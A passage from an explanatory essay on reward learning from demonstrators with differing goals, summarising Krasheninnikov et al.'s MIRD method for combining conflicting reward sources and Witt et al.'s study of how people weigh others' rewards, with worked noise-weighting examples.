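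It makes sense to admit recordings based on the drivers' goals, then choose among them based on results. Cases where the two conflict are worth checking. If a driver's goal is close to the target's but her recordings make the car worse, she may lack skill or have driven an unsuitable vehicle. If her goal is far from the target's but her recordings help, either she is teaching a useful skill or the measure of success is incomplete, and someone should watch the recordings to find out which.

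### When sources conflict and none can be ruled out

Sometimes the evidence about the target itself conflicts. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. If one learner relies only on her words and another only on her behaviour, both will be confident and at least one will be wrong.

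The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. Suppose one source puts the target's speed coefficient at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.8, both with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying gives an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The learner is now more certain than it would be with either source alone, even though its estimate is more than eight standard deviations from both values. That certainty would be justified if both sources' errors were modeled correctly, but then the sources would almost never disagree by this much. The disagreement is a sign that at least one model of the evidence is wrong, so the learner should become less certain.

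Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore look for a wider distribution over possible goals. They assume the learner has to act now but can find out more later, so it needs to earn some reward while keeping its options open. They want the distribution to have four properties:

- **It covers combinations of the sources.** One source may be wrong about speed and the other about safety. If the sources give (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the learner should also consider (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2).
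- **It covers the trade-offs in between.** The true balance between two features may lie between those that the sources suggest.
- **It is informative about behaviour.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the goals in the distribution should lead to it too. A household robot shouldn't have to ask whether to wash dishes with soap when both sources favour soap.
- **It balances the two behaviours.** The goals should produce each source's behaviour about equally often, so that a source with larger numbers doesn't dominate.

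They illustrate the second property with an assistant that books flights for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheaper ones. The last column shows how much an hour of her time has to be worth for each flight to be the best choice:

| Price | Duration | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2 | 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
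| $6 | 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9 | 1 hour | more than $3 |

Alice's words suggest she wants the last flight, but her past choices suggest the first. An assistant that averaged the two goals equally would book the $2 flight without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to treat all four as possible and check with Alice before booking.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with the behaviour that each goal produces. To draw one possible goal, it takes these steps:

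1. Draw a random share *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run follows the first source's goal with probability *b* and the second's otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.

Repeating this gives a distribution over goals. In the experiments, *b* was usually close to 0 or 1, which made many of the goals closely resemble one source or the other.

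If the learner plans with the same degree of randomness as in the simulated runs, its behaviour under every goal in the distribution is, by construction, a mixture of the behaviours under the two sources. Whatever the true goal is, following any of these goals is then no worse than following the worse source and no better than following the better one. This rules out compromises that would do better than both. For example, an even mixture of the behaviours under the hurried and cautious goals contains little steady driving. If speed and safety are the only features, a reward that explains this mixture has to give both negative coefficients, because steady driving has the highest total of speed and safety. MIRD would then infer a reward that penalises speed and safety, even though both sources reward them.

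A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates runs for every feature-by-feature combination of the two sources. It has the first two properties, which MIRD lacks, but is less informative about behaviour. It also involves many more goals, with 4 combinations for two features and over a million for the 20 features that a BERS encoder learns.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven methods in a small grid world where an agent cooks. It can turn flour into pasta or into dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't reverse any step. The agent avoided actions that would make it harder to achieve goals in its distribution. They ran each test five times:

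- **Cake or toast, with pasta second.** One source valued cake at 3 and the other valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. MIRD made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, since the sources could both be wrong about their favourites, which would make pasta the best choice. Either can be right, depending on how far one trusts the sources.
- **Both sources favour cake.** Every method made cake except one that combined the sources by multiplying normal distributions. It gave cake a mean value of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so it made none.
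- **Unequal numbers.** One source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the two rewards together always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least affected by the imbalance and mostly made dough, though they sometimes did nothing.

The last test is a version of the rescaling check. A BERS mixture is also a single weighted sum of goals, so it can fail in the same way, and the sum doesn't show that the sources disagreed. The company could instead have the car do whatever suits all the plausible goals and stop to ask before a step that would rule one out. For example, the car could follow the road that leads to both the motorway and the town centre, then ask the passenger before the junction.

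MIRD isn't ready for a real car. It needs a known environment with few enough states to list, and it runs inverse reinforcement learning again for every goal it samples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested it with only two sources and did not test how well it works when the agent can ask questions.

### Treating other people's rewards as noisy evidence

People often learn from others whose tastes are similar but not identical to their own, for example when they read restaurant reviews. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues studied this in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (2024). Participants played in groups of four. Each had a grid of 121 tiles, where neighbouring tiles had similar rewards, and 14 clicks to collect as much reward as possible. Everyone could see where the others clicked and what they earned. The rewards on the four grids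 had a correlation of about 0.6, so a tile that was good for one player was probably good for the others but seldom their best.

Witt and colleagues compared four models of how people choose:

- **Asocial learning** ignores the other players.
- **Decision biasing** makes a player more likely to choose tiles that others have just chosen, whatever those tiles earned.
- **Value shaping** raises a tile's value if another player earned more there than expected, but doesn't change the values of nearby tiles.
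- **Social generalization** uses the others' results like the player's own, including to predict nearby tiles, but treats them as noisier.

In simulations where the best-scoring players multiplied, every starting population ended up using only social generalization. In an experiment with 128 people, the probability that social generalization best described the group was 0.98. When 156 people played with a correlation of only 0.1, asocial learning was the best model with a probability of 0.999, so people seem to consider how relevant others' results are before using them. A third experiment, with 132 people, alternated between group rounds and rounds played alone. Social generalization was again the best model for the group rounds, with a probability of 0.94, and people scored higher in those rounds.

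People were more sceptical of others than they should have been. The noise they added to others' results averaged 12.55 in the first experiment, while the best value in the simulations was 3.29, and those who added less tended to earn more. But adding none, which means trusting others' results as much as one's own, did not work well either.

A learner could use the same idea with demonstrators by giving each one a different amount of extra noise. When it averages several measurements of the same thing, the best weight for each is proportional to 1 divided by its noise variance. Suppose a result from the target task has a variance of 1. The learner adds 1 for an aligned driver and 9 for a misaligned one, which makes their variances 2 and 10. With one result from each driver, the shares are:

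| Results from the target task | Share of target results | Share of aligned driver | Share of misaligned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 10 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

The noise level therefore sets the drivers' weights relative to each other and makes their total influence shrink as target evidence arrives. BERS needs a separate schedule to shrink that influence. The learner could set the extra noise from the average squared difference between a driver's estimated rewards and the target's on the same steps. In Witt and colleagues' experiments, all four players' grids were about equally correlated, so the results don't show whether people would adjust the noise for each person.

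Treating a driver's different goal as independent noise in each record gives her too much weight when she supplies many records. Her goal differs from the target's in the same way every time, so the errors don't average out. The learner should instead give each driver one unknown offset that all her records share. Suppose the offset has a variance of 9, and each record, like each target result, has noise with a variance of 1. If the learner treats the offset as independent noise, 100 of her records count for as much as ten target results. If it treats the offset as shared, they count for about a ninth of one.
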